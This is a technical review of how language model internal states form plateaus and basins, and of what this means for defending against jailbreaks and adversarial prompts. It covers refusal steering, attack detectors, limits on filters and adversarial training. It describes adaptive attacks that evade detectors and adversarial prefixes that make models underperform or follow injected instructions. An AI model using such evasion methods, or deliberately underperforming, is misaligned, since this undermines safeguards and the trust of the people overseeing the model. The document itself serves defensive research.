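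The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In untrained models, the movement was close to constant. This fits Vrabel and colleagues' suggestion that training favours functions whose output stays the same between similar inputs. Blending after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B gave smoother curves that still had a jump near the middle. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

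They suggest that the plateaus correspond to differences in meaning, but their larger sample suggests that the plateaus simply reflect differences in the last token. The pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, even when the passages were unrelated, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After one layer, the state at the last position probably still encodes mainly the last token. All the earlier words come from the first prompt, whatever the value of α.

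A nearly straight curve also does not show that two states share a plateau, because dividing by d(1) makes every curve rise from 0 to 1, whether the final state moved a little or a lot.

The flat stretches matter more for connectivity than the jump because they show that the region around a real state is wide, at least in the directions tested. The jump lies between two states that usually produce different outputs, so there had to be a boundary between them whether or not each behaviour region is connected.

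### How the plateaus form

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened them further and sharpened the boundary. The strength of this effect depended mainly on how many layers separated the one where they inserted the blend from the one where they measured the result.

A small calculation shows how mild bending in each layer can add up. Suppose every layer moves a state that is a fraction α of the way from A to B to a new position

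3α² − 2α³.

A state 40% of the way along would be at 35% after one layer, 28% after two and 3% after five. At the midpoint, each layer would multiply the slope by 1.5, so ten layers would multiply it by about 58.

Each transformer layer has an attention step and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of every feedforward block at its average along the line, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. The plateaus also remained in a version of GPT-2 Large without the steps that rescale the vectors.

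Feedforward blocks also produce the much smaller linear pieces of a ReLU network. A ReLU unit outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. In a simple feedforward network, the points where a unit switches between these two behaviours divide the input space into pieces. Within each piece, the whole network computes a single linear function plus a constant. Each piece is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

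A linear piece is therefore connected, but it is not a behaviour region. The output can change a great deal within one piece if the slope is steep, and it can stay nearly constant across many pieces. Janiak and colleagues compared the two scales in Qwen2-0.5B by counting the units, or gates, in the last layer whose sign differed between the ends of a line. They typically found hundreds or thousands, out of 4,864, on lines that seemed to cross only one plateau boundary. This is a low estimate of the number of pieces crossed, because it covers one layer and misses any gate that switches and switches back. (Qwen2's gates are smooth, so its pieces are only approximately linear.)

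In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that these switches were more densely packed at the plateau boundary than elsewhere on the line. The boundary may therefore be the combined effect of many small switches.

### Error correction and the shape of a plateau

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about how networks store features. Many researchers think that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then interfere slightly with one another, and the interference would grow from layer to layer unless the network suppressed small deviations. A plateau could be a sign of this error correction.

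A commenter on their report objected that plateaus do not require superposition. The commenter argued that a model that behaves correctly on ordinary text should have them anyway, because the right answer does not depend on every small variation in the text. Heimersheim replied that the results still seem to need some form of error correction, but agreed that it need not be the kind the theory predicts.

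*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely plateaus are related to features. The study used artificial internal states built from features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a short list of features. The artificial states did not have plateaus like those of real states, so either the extracted features or the way they were combined left out something that affects the model's behaviour.

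Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared perturbations along a single candidate feature direction with mixtures of two. They describe the size of a perturbation with components a and b along the two directions as

(|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ)^(1/p).

If p = 2, this is the ordinary length, and direction makes no difference. If p = 4, an equal mixture of length 1 has a size of only 0.84, so a plateau would reach about 19% further along the mixture than along either direction alone. The models were less robust along single directions than along mixtures, which corresponds to a p above 2. Plateaus therefore seem to be narrowest in the directions that carry meaning, much as image regions are narrowest in the few directions the classifier is most sensitive to.

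### Basins, steering and refusal

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states, a method called steering. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, argue that steering works by moving a state from one plateau-like basin to another. They study circular paths

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

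where x is a real state, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a perpendicular direction of length 1. They pass the circle through a few layers and measure how fast the output moves as θ changes. Slow stretches are basins, and they call the fast stretches between them barriers. These are peaks in speed, not in loss, so the output can cross one while moving between two equally good answers.

In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, a peak in speed usually separated two real states from random texts, while pairs of synthetic states with similar statistics tended to share a basin. Peak height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random texts usually call for different next words, so separate basins do not show that any single behaviour has a disconnected region.

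Their case study of refusal comes closer to describing a region of similar behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they took the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction. Many states had two basins along this direction, one containing states from refusals and the other containing states from compliant answers. When they moved only the state at the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the states at later tokens tended to fall in refusal basins too. These maps come from a few example answers, and they don't show whether the refusal basins at different tokens belong to one connected region.

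Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea at a larger scale by steering Llama from English to Chinese. One method used the same strength for every token, tuned in advance on 1,000 tokens from Wikipedia. The other chose a strength for each token that moved its state to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of other web text, the share of outputs still not in Chinese was 8.2% with the fixed strength and 6.6% with the adaptive one. On new Wikipedia text, the difference was smaller, 11.2% against 10.6%. The best possible strength for each token would have lowered the share to 3.9% on the web text and 4.4% on Wikipedia, so the basins predict where the behaviour changes, but not perfectly.

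A single refusal direction may also be too simple. Finlayson and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose paper describes the geometry of refusal in terms of "concept cones", for the view that one or more directions control it. A cone of this kind contains every combination

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

of k vectors in which none of the weights c is negative. Any blend of two such combinations also has no negative weights, so the straight line between them stays inside the cone. If every vector in the cone made a model refuse, the vectors would form one connected family.

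A shift also has to be strong enough to work and weak enough not to spoil the output. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, equally long, and each only just long enough to cause refusal. Halfway along the straight line between them, the vector is 29% shorter and may no longer work. A curved path that keeps the length constant would avoid this problem. Establishing a cone requires showing that the combinations between v₁ and v₂ work, as well as each vector separately.

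### One shift for every prompt

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested combinations of this kind for other behaviours. The researchers froze a model and trained one vector for each layer, which they added to the internal state at every position of every prompt. These vectors could make the model answer in French, write in bullet points or apply a simple rule to the input.

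In their most demanding test, Gröger and colleagues used shifts trained on two different kinds of answer. For each of French, German and Spanish, they trained one shift on the answers a model gave when instructed to use the language, and the other on the model's ordinary answers, translated by a separate system. They then scored the behaviour at five points on the straight line between the two shifts.

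The behaviour persisted along all 33 such lines, one for each of the 11 models in each of the three languages. The lowest score at any interior point of a line had a median of 98% of the endpoints' score in French and German and 100% in Spanish, and it never fell below 86%. The behaviour did not persist along any of the 33 lines from a trained shift towards a random vector of the same length.

They also tested 369 lines between shifts for the same behaviour from different training runs, covering ten behaviours and 18 models. The lowest score along each line had a median of 100% of the endpoints' score. For five rule-based behaviours, the median was 98% and the lowest value was 90%, for a letter cipher.

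The random lines are a weaker control than they seem from their score of 0 out of 33. A random shift does not produce the behaviour, so a line towards it has to leave the region at some point, whereas the trained lines start and end inside the region. The control does show that a shift of the right length is not enough to produce the behaviour.

In Tulu-3-8B-SFT, shifts for the same behaviour had a cosine similarity of 0.13, or about 83 degrees apart. If two such shifts were equally long, their midpoint's component along each would be 57% of that shift's length. In other tests, Gröger and colleagues rotated and rescaled shifts for four behaviours, and the shifts lost about half their effect once this component fell to 70%. Yet points on the lines between trained shifts showed no such loss.

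A simple explanation is that the behaviour depends mainly on one hidden direction w. Each training run finds a shift with the necessary component along w, plus other parts that have little effect and differ from run to run. If b₁ · w = b₂ · w = 1, then every point on the line between the two shifts satisfies

[(1 − t)b₁ + tb₂] · w = 1.

Rotating towards a random direction reduces this component, while moving to another trained shift preserves it. The region would then be a slab between two parallel planes, like the region for a network that computes a weighted sum, and would be connected for the same reason. Real regions are not quite this simple, since the effect halved after a rotation of about 44 degrees towards a random direction but only about 26 degrees towards the shift for another behaviour.

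Gröger and colleagues conclude that the shifts for a behaviour form one connected region, but they tested only pairs of shifts. If the 33 lines were independent, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 9% of similar pairs would fail. Some of the models belong to the same family, so this limit is less precise. Training may also favour one part of the region. If every run starts from a shift of zero, as in several of their other experiments, the runs may reach only the nearest piece and miss others.

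They also mapped planes that each pass through four trained shifts. The region for French was a bounded patch on these planes, while the region for bullet points filled the whole measured area. This extends the evidence beyond single lines, but every plane still passes through trained shifts. A shift in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coordinates, so a plane covers very little of the space.

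The test also varies the model's settings rather than its inputs. Each point on a line is a shift applied to every prompt, and its score is an average over many prompts. Adding a constant vector after each layer is equivalent to giving that layer an extra set of weights. The result is therefore more like mode connectivity between trained networks than a path between two prompts.

There may be no prompt that shifts every internal state by the same vector. Gröger and colleagues compared fine-tuning with placing worked examples in the prompt, and found that the average changes in internal state from the two methods were nearly perpendicular. The two methods can produce similar behaviour through different internal changes, so a connection between shifts is not evidence that prompts with the same effect are connected.

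### Counting the pieces of a cloud

Persistent homology finds connected pieces, loops and hollow spaces in a finite set of points. It links any two points that are closer than a distance r, and tracks how these features change as r grows. At r = 0, every point is a separate piece. The pieces merge as r increases, until only one is left. Pieces that stay separate over a wide range of r are probably real clusters.

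Researchers have applied the method to models' internal states, for example with one point for each prompt or token. But the number of pieces among these points can differ from the number in a behaviour region, because the method doesn't measure how the model behaves between the points. In the toy example at δ = 0.2, points sampled only near A and C would form two clusters, even though the region is a single ring. Conversely, two groups of states on either side of a thin barrier would merge into one piece once r exceeded the gap between them.

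In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used persistent homology to study adversarial prompts in six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2. Their point clouds resemble behaviour regions even less, because each point is a token in a single prompt, and two tokens are close if they attend strongly to each other. A separate piece of the cloud is therefore a group of tokens, not a group of prompts with the same effect.

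Tsai and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with prompts that began with an adversarial prefix, using 20 samples per condition in each model. Some prefixes were meant to make the model underperform, and others to make it follow injected instructions. The loops in the adversarial prompts' clouds tended to be shorter-lived or less varied, which they interpret as a simplification of the attention pattern. However, the prefixes meant to cause underperformance also raised the maximum number of loops, which does not fit that interpretation well.

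Length could explain part of the difference. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so when a prefix makes the prompt longer, the average pair of tokens gets less attention. In the code injection example, the ordinary prompt also begins with a short instruction, which partly controls for length. The underperformance prefix example has no such control, and a harmless prefix of the same length would make the comparison fairer.

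## What does connectivity imply for defending a model?

Straight lines from real images to adversarial ones usually cross much higher barriers than lines between two real images. Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to build a detector for attacks.

### Detecting attacks from their barriers

The network first classifies the incoming image. The program then blends that image, in varying proportions, with a stored reference image that the network puts in the same class with very low loss, and records the loss for each blend. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses these losses and the network's class scores for the incoming image, sorted from highest to lowest, to decide whether the image is adversarial. This classifier labels each new case according to the most similar cases in its training data.

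Vrabel and colleagues tested the detector on VGG-16 with an existing benchmark of five attacks. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best of five rival detectors for each attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, barriers | CIFAR-10, best rival | CIFAR-100, barriers | CIFAR-100, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
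| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

The detector outperformed competing methods on Carlini–Wagner attacks with both datasets, but on DeepFool attacks only with CIFAR-10. Vrabel and colleagues suggest that these two attacks push an image towards a particular wrong class, which creates a clear barrier, while FGSM, BIM and PGD only push it away from the right class. That doesn't explain why the detector did about as well on BIM and PGD as on DeepFool. FGSM takes a single step, unlike BIM and PGD, and this may matter more than whether an attack pushes towards a particular class.

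Even 93.7% accuracy would be too low for many uses. If the detector were that accurate on both real and adversarial images, and one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 1.5% of the images it flagged would be adversarial.

The benchmark also contains no attack designed to evade this detector. Vrabel and colleagues note that attackers can easily fool most defences by adapting to them. An attacker could look for an altered image with a low loss along the whole line to the reference. Such images exist for at least some references. For example, the model still gave the label "goose" to every image on the line between the real goose and the image that looked like a terrier. The defender could respond by choosing the reference at random from many real images, so that the attacker would need a low loss along many lines at once.

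A text version of the detector could blend the embeddings of two prompts. The blends would not be text, but the detector needs only their loss. Choosing the reference is harder. Two stored prompts might be enough for a spam filter, which has two classes, but a chatbot has no short list of possible answers. The defender could use a coarse behaviour such as compliance instead, but there may be a barrier between a request for a recipe and a request for a poem even though both are harmless. The defender would therefore first need to measure the barriers between ordinary prompts. If they are as high as the barriers between ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, the method can't distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

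### Detecting unusual prompts

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses geometry to detect adversarial prompts without running the target model. The method trains a small separate network to tell which of four datasets a harmless prompt came from, then measures two properties of each prompt inside that network.

The first is local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which nearby points spread out. If μ is the average distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbours and w is the distance to the furthest of them, the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

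μ / (w − μ).

For points spread evenly through D dimensions, μ is about D/(D + 1) times w, so the formula gives D. The average score was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones.

The second property, which they call text curvature, measures how sharply the direction changes from one word's vector u to the next word's vector v:

angle between u and v / (1/|u| + 1/|v|).

Adversarial prompts scored at least 30% higher on this measure inside the network, but only about 10% higher when Yung and colleagues used the word embeddings alone.

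A classifier using these measures was 99.2% accurate on 2,519 prompts. It caught every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. Accuracy fell to about 90% when the classifier had seen no adversarial prompts in training.

These results may partly reflect differences between the datasets. The harmless and adversarial prompts came from separate collections, so the classifier could have learned their styles. This problem is clearest in a test on nine other languages, where accuracy was 99.4%. The adversarial prompts were in those languages, but the harmless ones came from the same four English datasets, so the classifier could have separated them by recognising English. A better test would use harmless prompts in the same nine languages, from collections not used in training.

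CurvaLID's curvature is also quite different from a barrier, because it describes the sequence of words within one prompt rather than a path between prompts. A prompt gets the same score whether the target model complies or refuses. So although CurvaLID may be a useful filter, its success is not evidence about the shape of any model's behaviour regions.

### What a continuous filter cannot do

A defender can rewrite suspicious prompts before the model reads them, instead of blocking them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on filters that do this in *The Defense Trilemma*. Munshi and colleagues apply this result to their maps of unsafe prompts and conclude that continuous filters can reshape unsafe regions but cannot eliminate them.

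Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's answer to input x is, with a threshold τ. An input is safe if f(x) < τ and unsafe if f(x) > τ. The filter D replaces x with D(x). The theorem assumes that:

1. The space of all inputs is connected, and any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap (as in any space with a distance).
2. Both f and D are continuous.
3. At least one input is safe and at least one is unsafe.
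4. The filter leaves every safe input unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.

Under these assumptions, D must also leave some borderline input z unchanged, with f(z) = τ, so it can't bring every score below the threshold.

The proof is short if we assume that a path joins a safe input to an unsafe one. Let z be the first point on the path, starting from the safe end, where the score reaches τ. Every earlier point is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. Since D is continuous, D(z) = z as well. Bhatt and colleagues prove the general case using closed sets and check the theory in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

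A filter that replaces every prompt with "What is the capital of France?" is continuous and removes every unsafe answer. The fourth assumption excludes this filter because it changes safe prompts too. Requiring only that safe prompts stay safe would not exclude it, since the replacement is safe. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version in which the filter may rewrite safe prompts as long as their scores stay the same. This version excludes the constant filter unless all safe prompts have the same score, but still allows a filter to replace a question about cooking with an equally harmless question about trains.

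The theorem assumes that the whole input space is connected, but it holds even if the unsafe region consists of thousands of separate pieces. It therefore provides no evidence about whether jailbreaks are connected.

It also says less about unsafe inputs than it may seem to. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter

D(x) = min(x, 0.5)

is continuous and leaves every safe input unchanged, yet no score exceeds 0.5 after filtering. The unsafe region has gone, and only borderline inputs remain. If the defender is willing to alter inputs that score between 0.45 and 0.5, the filter min(x, 0.45) makes every input safe. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless if borderline answers are benign.

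This example depends on the unsafe region reaching the end of the line. If only inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 were unsafe, a continuous filter that left the safe inputs on both sides unchanged would still have to output every value in between. Every unsafe input could therefore still reach the model, though perhaps from a different original input. The no-retraction theorem, a classical result in topology, extends this to any number of dimensions. If safe inputs surround a ball of unsafe ones, a continuous filter that leaves the safe inputs unchanged must still output every input in the ball. A small enclosed region can therefore be harder for a continuous filter to remove than a large one at the edge of the space.

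### How much the filter tests show

Bhatt and colleagues take another route to inputs that stay strictly unsafe, by limiting how fast the filter and the score can change. Suppose D never stretches distances by more than a factor K. Since D leaves z unchanged, it moves any other input x by at most K + 1 times the distance from x to z. If the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance moved, then

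f(D(x)) ≥ f(x) − ℓ(K + 1) × distance(x, z).

An input stays unsafe if its score exceeds τ by more than the amount subtracted here. This requires the score to rise steeply away from z but change slowly in the directions the filter moves inputs.

Munshi and colleagues tested three filters on Llama-3-8B. One screens out text that a language model finds improbable, one paraphrases prompts, and one rewrites them according to a set of principles. The number of unsafe cells below follows from their percentages:

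| Filter | Estimated K | Filled cells, share of map | Unsafe cells, share of filled | Unsafe cells | Original unsafe cells still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.0% | 93.9% | 370 | – |
| Improbable text | 21.39 | 52.6% | 94.2% | 310 | 76.5% |
| Paraphrase | 22.95 | 50.9% | 89.0% | 283 | 70.0% |
| Principles | 13.14 | 18.7% | 91.5% | 107 | 27.3% |

They emphasise that the unsafe share of filled cells hardly fell. But the number of unsafe cells fell by about 71% with the third filter. Most of the cells that were no longer unsafe were empty rather than safe, so the map doesn't show what happened to prompts of those kinds.

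They also report no violations of the bound

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK × distance from x to the nearest safe input,

where L is the fastest rate at which the score changes anywhere on the map, estimated at 6.75. This bound could not have failed. With the smallest K in the table, it is already about −3 one cell away from a safe input, and scores can't be negative. Even when it is positive, it never exceeds τ, so it cannot show that an input stays unsafe.

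Their condition for a whole region to persist is that its margin above the threshold, estimated at 0.375, exceeds ℓ(K + 1). With the smallest K, ℓ would have to be below 0.027. A filter that moved a prompt from one corner of the map to the opposite corner would then change the prompt's score by less than 0.04. The condition therefore applies only to filters that barely affect the score.

The three filters don't clearly fit the assumptions either. Paraphrasing changes safe prompts, and a filter with a fixed cutoff for improbable text is discontinuous because it treats prompts on either side of the cutoff differently. Estimating a finite K from a grid doesn't show that a filter is continuous, because any function on a finite grid has a finite K.

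In separate simulations, Bhatt and colleagues applied filters directly to the cells of a map for GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which 66 of 82 filled cells were unsafe. One smooth filter moved every cell almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell fastest, and 68 cells were unsafe afterwards. The theorem correctly predicted that three of these would remain unsafe. A discontinuous filter that could jump up to eight cells towards safety left no cells unsafe. The simulations suggest that a defender may prefer a discontinuous filter, but they don't show that a program could rewrite real prompts this way.

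### What continuity means for text

Text is a discrete space, so distinct strings cannot be arbitrarily close together, and every function from strings to strings meets the theorem's continuity requirement. The theorem still does not apply, because it first assumes that the input space is connected. A discrete space with more than one point is not connected in the topological sense, even though chains of edits join the strings.

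Bhatt and colleagues give the smallest counterexample, which has one safe input, one unsafe input, and a filter that replaces the unsafe input with the safe one. This filter is continuous, leaves the safe input unchanged and removes the unsafe answer. An equivalent filter for all possible prompts would replace every unsafe prompt with a request for a polite refusal. It is difficult to build because it has to recognise every unsafe prompt, but topology does not rule it out.

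On a finite set of inputs, a filter that leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes all others safe must map two different inputs to the same output. If it turns an unsafe input u into a safe input s, it also leaves s unchanged, so both end up as s. This loses information, but so does refusing many different requests in the same way, and the defender can keep a log of the original prompts.

The other response is to extend the scores of a finite set of prompts to a continuous space. The theorem then applies to every continuous filter on that space, but the resulting borderline input may not correspond to any prompt. A real text filter also doesn't have to be continuous on that space. On the maps made by Munshi and colleagues, even the score is not strictly a function of position, since two prompts with the same coordinates can get different answers.

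The theorem does not cover many practical defences. Bhatt and colleagues say it excludes hard blocklists, output filters, human review and changes to the model itself.

### Training on regions instead of examples

Changing the model itself also lets a defender work on a whole region at once. Before chatbots, researchers did this for text classifiers with lists of interchangeable words. If a sentence has 20 words and each has five acceptable versions, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sentences, which is too many to train on all of them.

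Instead, the researcher can take the convex hull of the embeddings e₁, …, eₘ on each list, which contains every blend

λ₁e₁ + … + λₘeₘ

whose weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to zero gives a real word, so the hull contains every word on the list. If the loss is at most δ for every combination of blends across the 20 positions, it is therefore at most δ for all 95 trillion sentences. The guarantee also proves linear connectivity, since the straight line between any two of the sentences stays inside the hulls.

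A model can handle every word correctly and still fail on a blend, so the guarantee is stricter than the defender needs. Its value also depends on the substitution lists. A list that treated "apples" and "bananas" as interchangeable would require the model to give the same answer when asked what colour either one is. The hulls also cover only the listed substitutions, so an attacker can still insert words or rephrase the whole sentence.

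Checking the hull is also difficult. A gradient search can miss the worst blend, so failing to find a high-loss blend doesn't prove that none exists. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the loss across the hull, and methods that calculate this limit layer by layer tend to overestimate the maximum loss.

Current methods for language models usually give up the guarantee and train on balls around the embeddings. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the procedure. For a harmful prompt with embeddings e, the program finds shifts δ*, each no longer than a radius ε, that make a harmful answer as likely as possible. It then adjusts the model's weights to increase

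log [p(safe answer | e + δ*) / p(harmful answer | e + δ*)].

A second term rewards correct answers to ordinary requests. Without it, a model could do well by refusing everything, much like the filter that replaces every prompt. Gradient descent can find the shifts much faster than a search through tokens can find a jailbreak.

However, a ball around one token's embedding may contain no other tokens. If two token embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B each had a typical length of 1.3 and were at right angles, they would be about 1.8 apart. Training on balls with a radius smaller than this would then give no direct guarantee for a prompt with even one different word.

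Fu and Wang offer a theory of why the training helps anyway. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper limit on its error under attack. This limit falls as the training radius grows. But the original inputs in their model are also continuous vectors, so the proof does not cover jumps between tokens.

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, but it made attacks much less successful in tests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested direct harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak. Against Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, the average success rate was 85.6% without adversarial training, 5.0% for a published adversarially trained version, and 7.5% for the researchers' own reproduction of that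 version. The published version answered 97.5% of a set of harmless requests and the reproduction answered 90%, compared with 100% for the original model.

They also changed how training combines the losses of different examples. Ordinary training uses the average, which can hide a few bad failures, just as the average loss along a path can hide a barrier. They used

T × ln(average of e^(loss/T)),

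where a smaller T gives more weight to the worst examples. For losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the ordinary average is 1, but this formula gives about 2.7 at T = 1 and approaches 4 as T shrinks. On Mistral-7B, this cut the average success rate from 10.0% to 5.6%.

On Llama-3-8B, one version of the method stopped every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. The evaluation used only 40 harmful requests, so the attacks' true success rate may be above 0%. An attack that worked 7% of the time would fail on all 40 about once in 18 tests. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also describes a trade-off, in which embedding-space training often improves robustness to several families of attack but makes models somewhat less effective.

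Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to internal states. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes it as an extension of embedding-space training. Its advantage may be that one ball could cover inputs far apart in embedding space, because prompts with very different words can have similar internal states. But the ball also contains states that no prompt produces, and training on those may waste effort or make the model refuse more often. Yung and colleagues cite training times of 12 GPU hours for one latent method and up to 128 for an earlier method, and say the latent method is hard to apply to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

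### Does connectivity make patching futile?

Whether jailbreaks can be fixed one at a time depends on how many other prompts each patch fixes, as well as on whether the jailbreaks form one connected region. Finding a single connected region therefore does not show that fixing them individually is hopeless. Munshi and colleagues describe the scattered unsafe regions of GPT-OSS-20B as "patchable" holes, but fragmentation alone is not enough to show that they can be patched.

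Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks exist and each patch fixes at most 100 neighbouring ones. The defender needs at least ten patches if the jailbreaks form a connected chain, but 1,000 if they are too far apart for one patch to fix two of them. One patch could fix an entire connected region if the region is small enough. Fragmentation therefore helps the defender only if there are few pieces and the defender can find them.

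Blocking one exact string is usually futile, whether or not the unsafe region is connected, because even fragile optimised strings can have thousands of neighbours with the same effect. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point for continuous scores. If an unsafe input's score exceeds the threshold by m, every input within a distance of m/L is also unsafe, where L is the score's Lipschitz constant, however many pieces the region has.

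A patch can even increase the number of pieces. Removing the middle of a chain of jailbreaks leaves two separate groups that still work. A defender therefore can't use the number of pieces as a measure of safety, because it can rise while the region shrinks.

Connectivity matters more for finding jailbreaks. If jailbreaks form one connected region, a search that makes small changes could in principle reach all of them from a single example. This would help attackers, but also defenders, who could collect training examples along the way. Vrabel and colleagues suggest sampling adversarial inputs along low-loss paths and retraining on them. If jailbreaks form several separate regions, a search could get stuck in one and leave the defender wrongly confident that the model is safe, so searches would need many different starting points.

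Retraining can also affect distant prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all inputs. A patch for one jailbreak might therefore block jailbreaks in a separate connected piece, or fail to block others in the same piece. To test whether connectivity matters, an experimenter could patch one jailbreak and compare the effect on two groups of other jailbreaks at the same distance from it. Known paths would connect the first group to the patched jailbreak, while an extensive search would have found no such path for the second.
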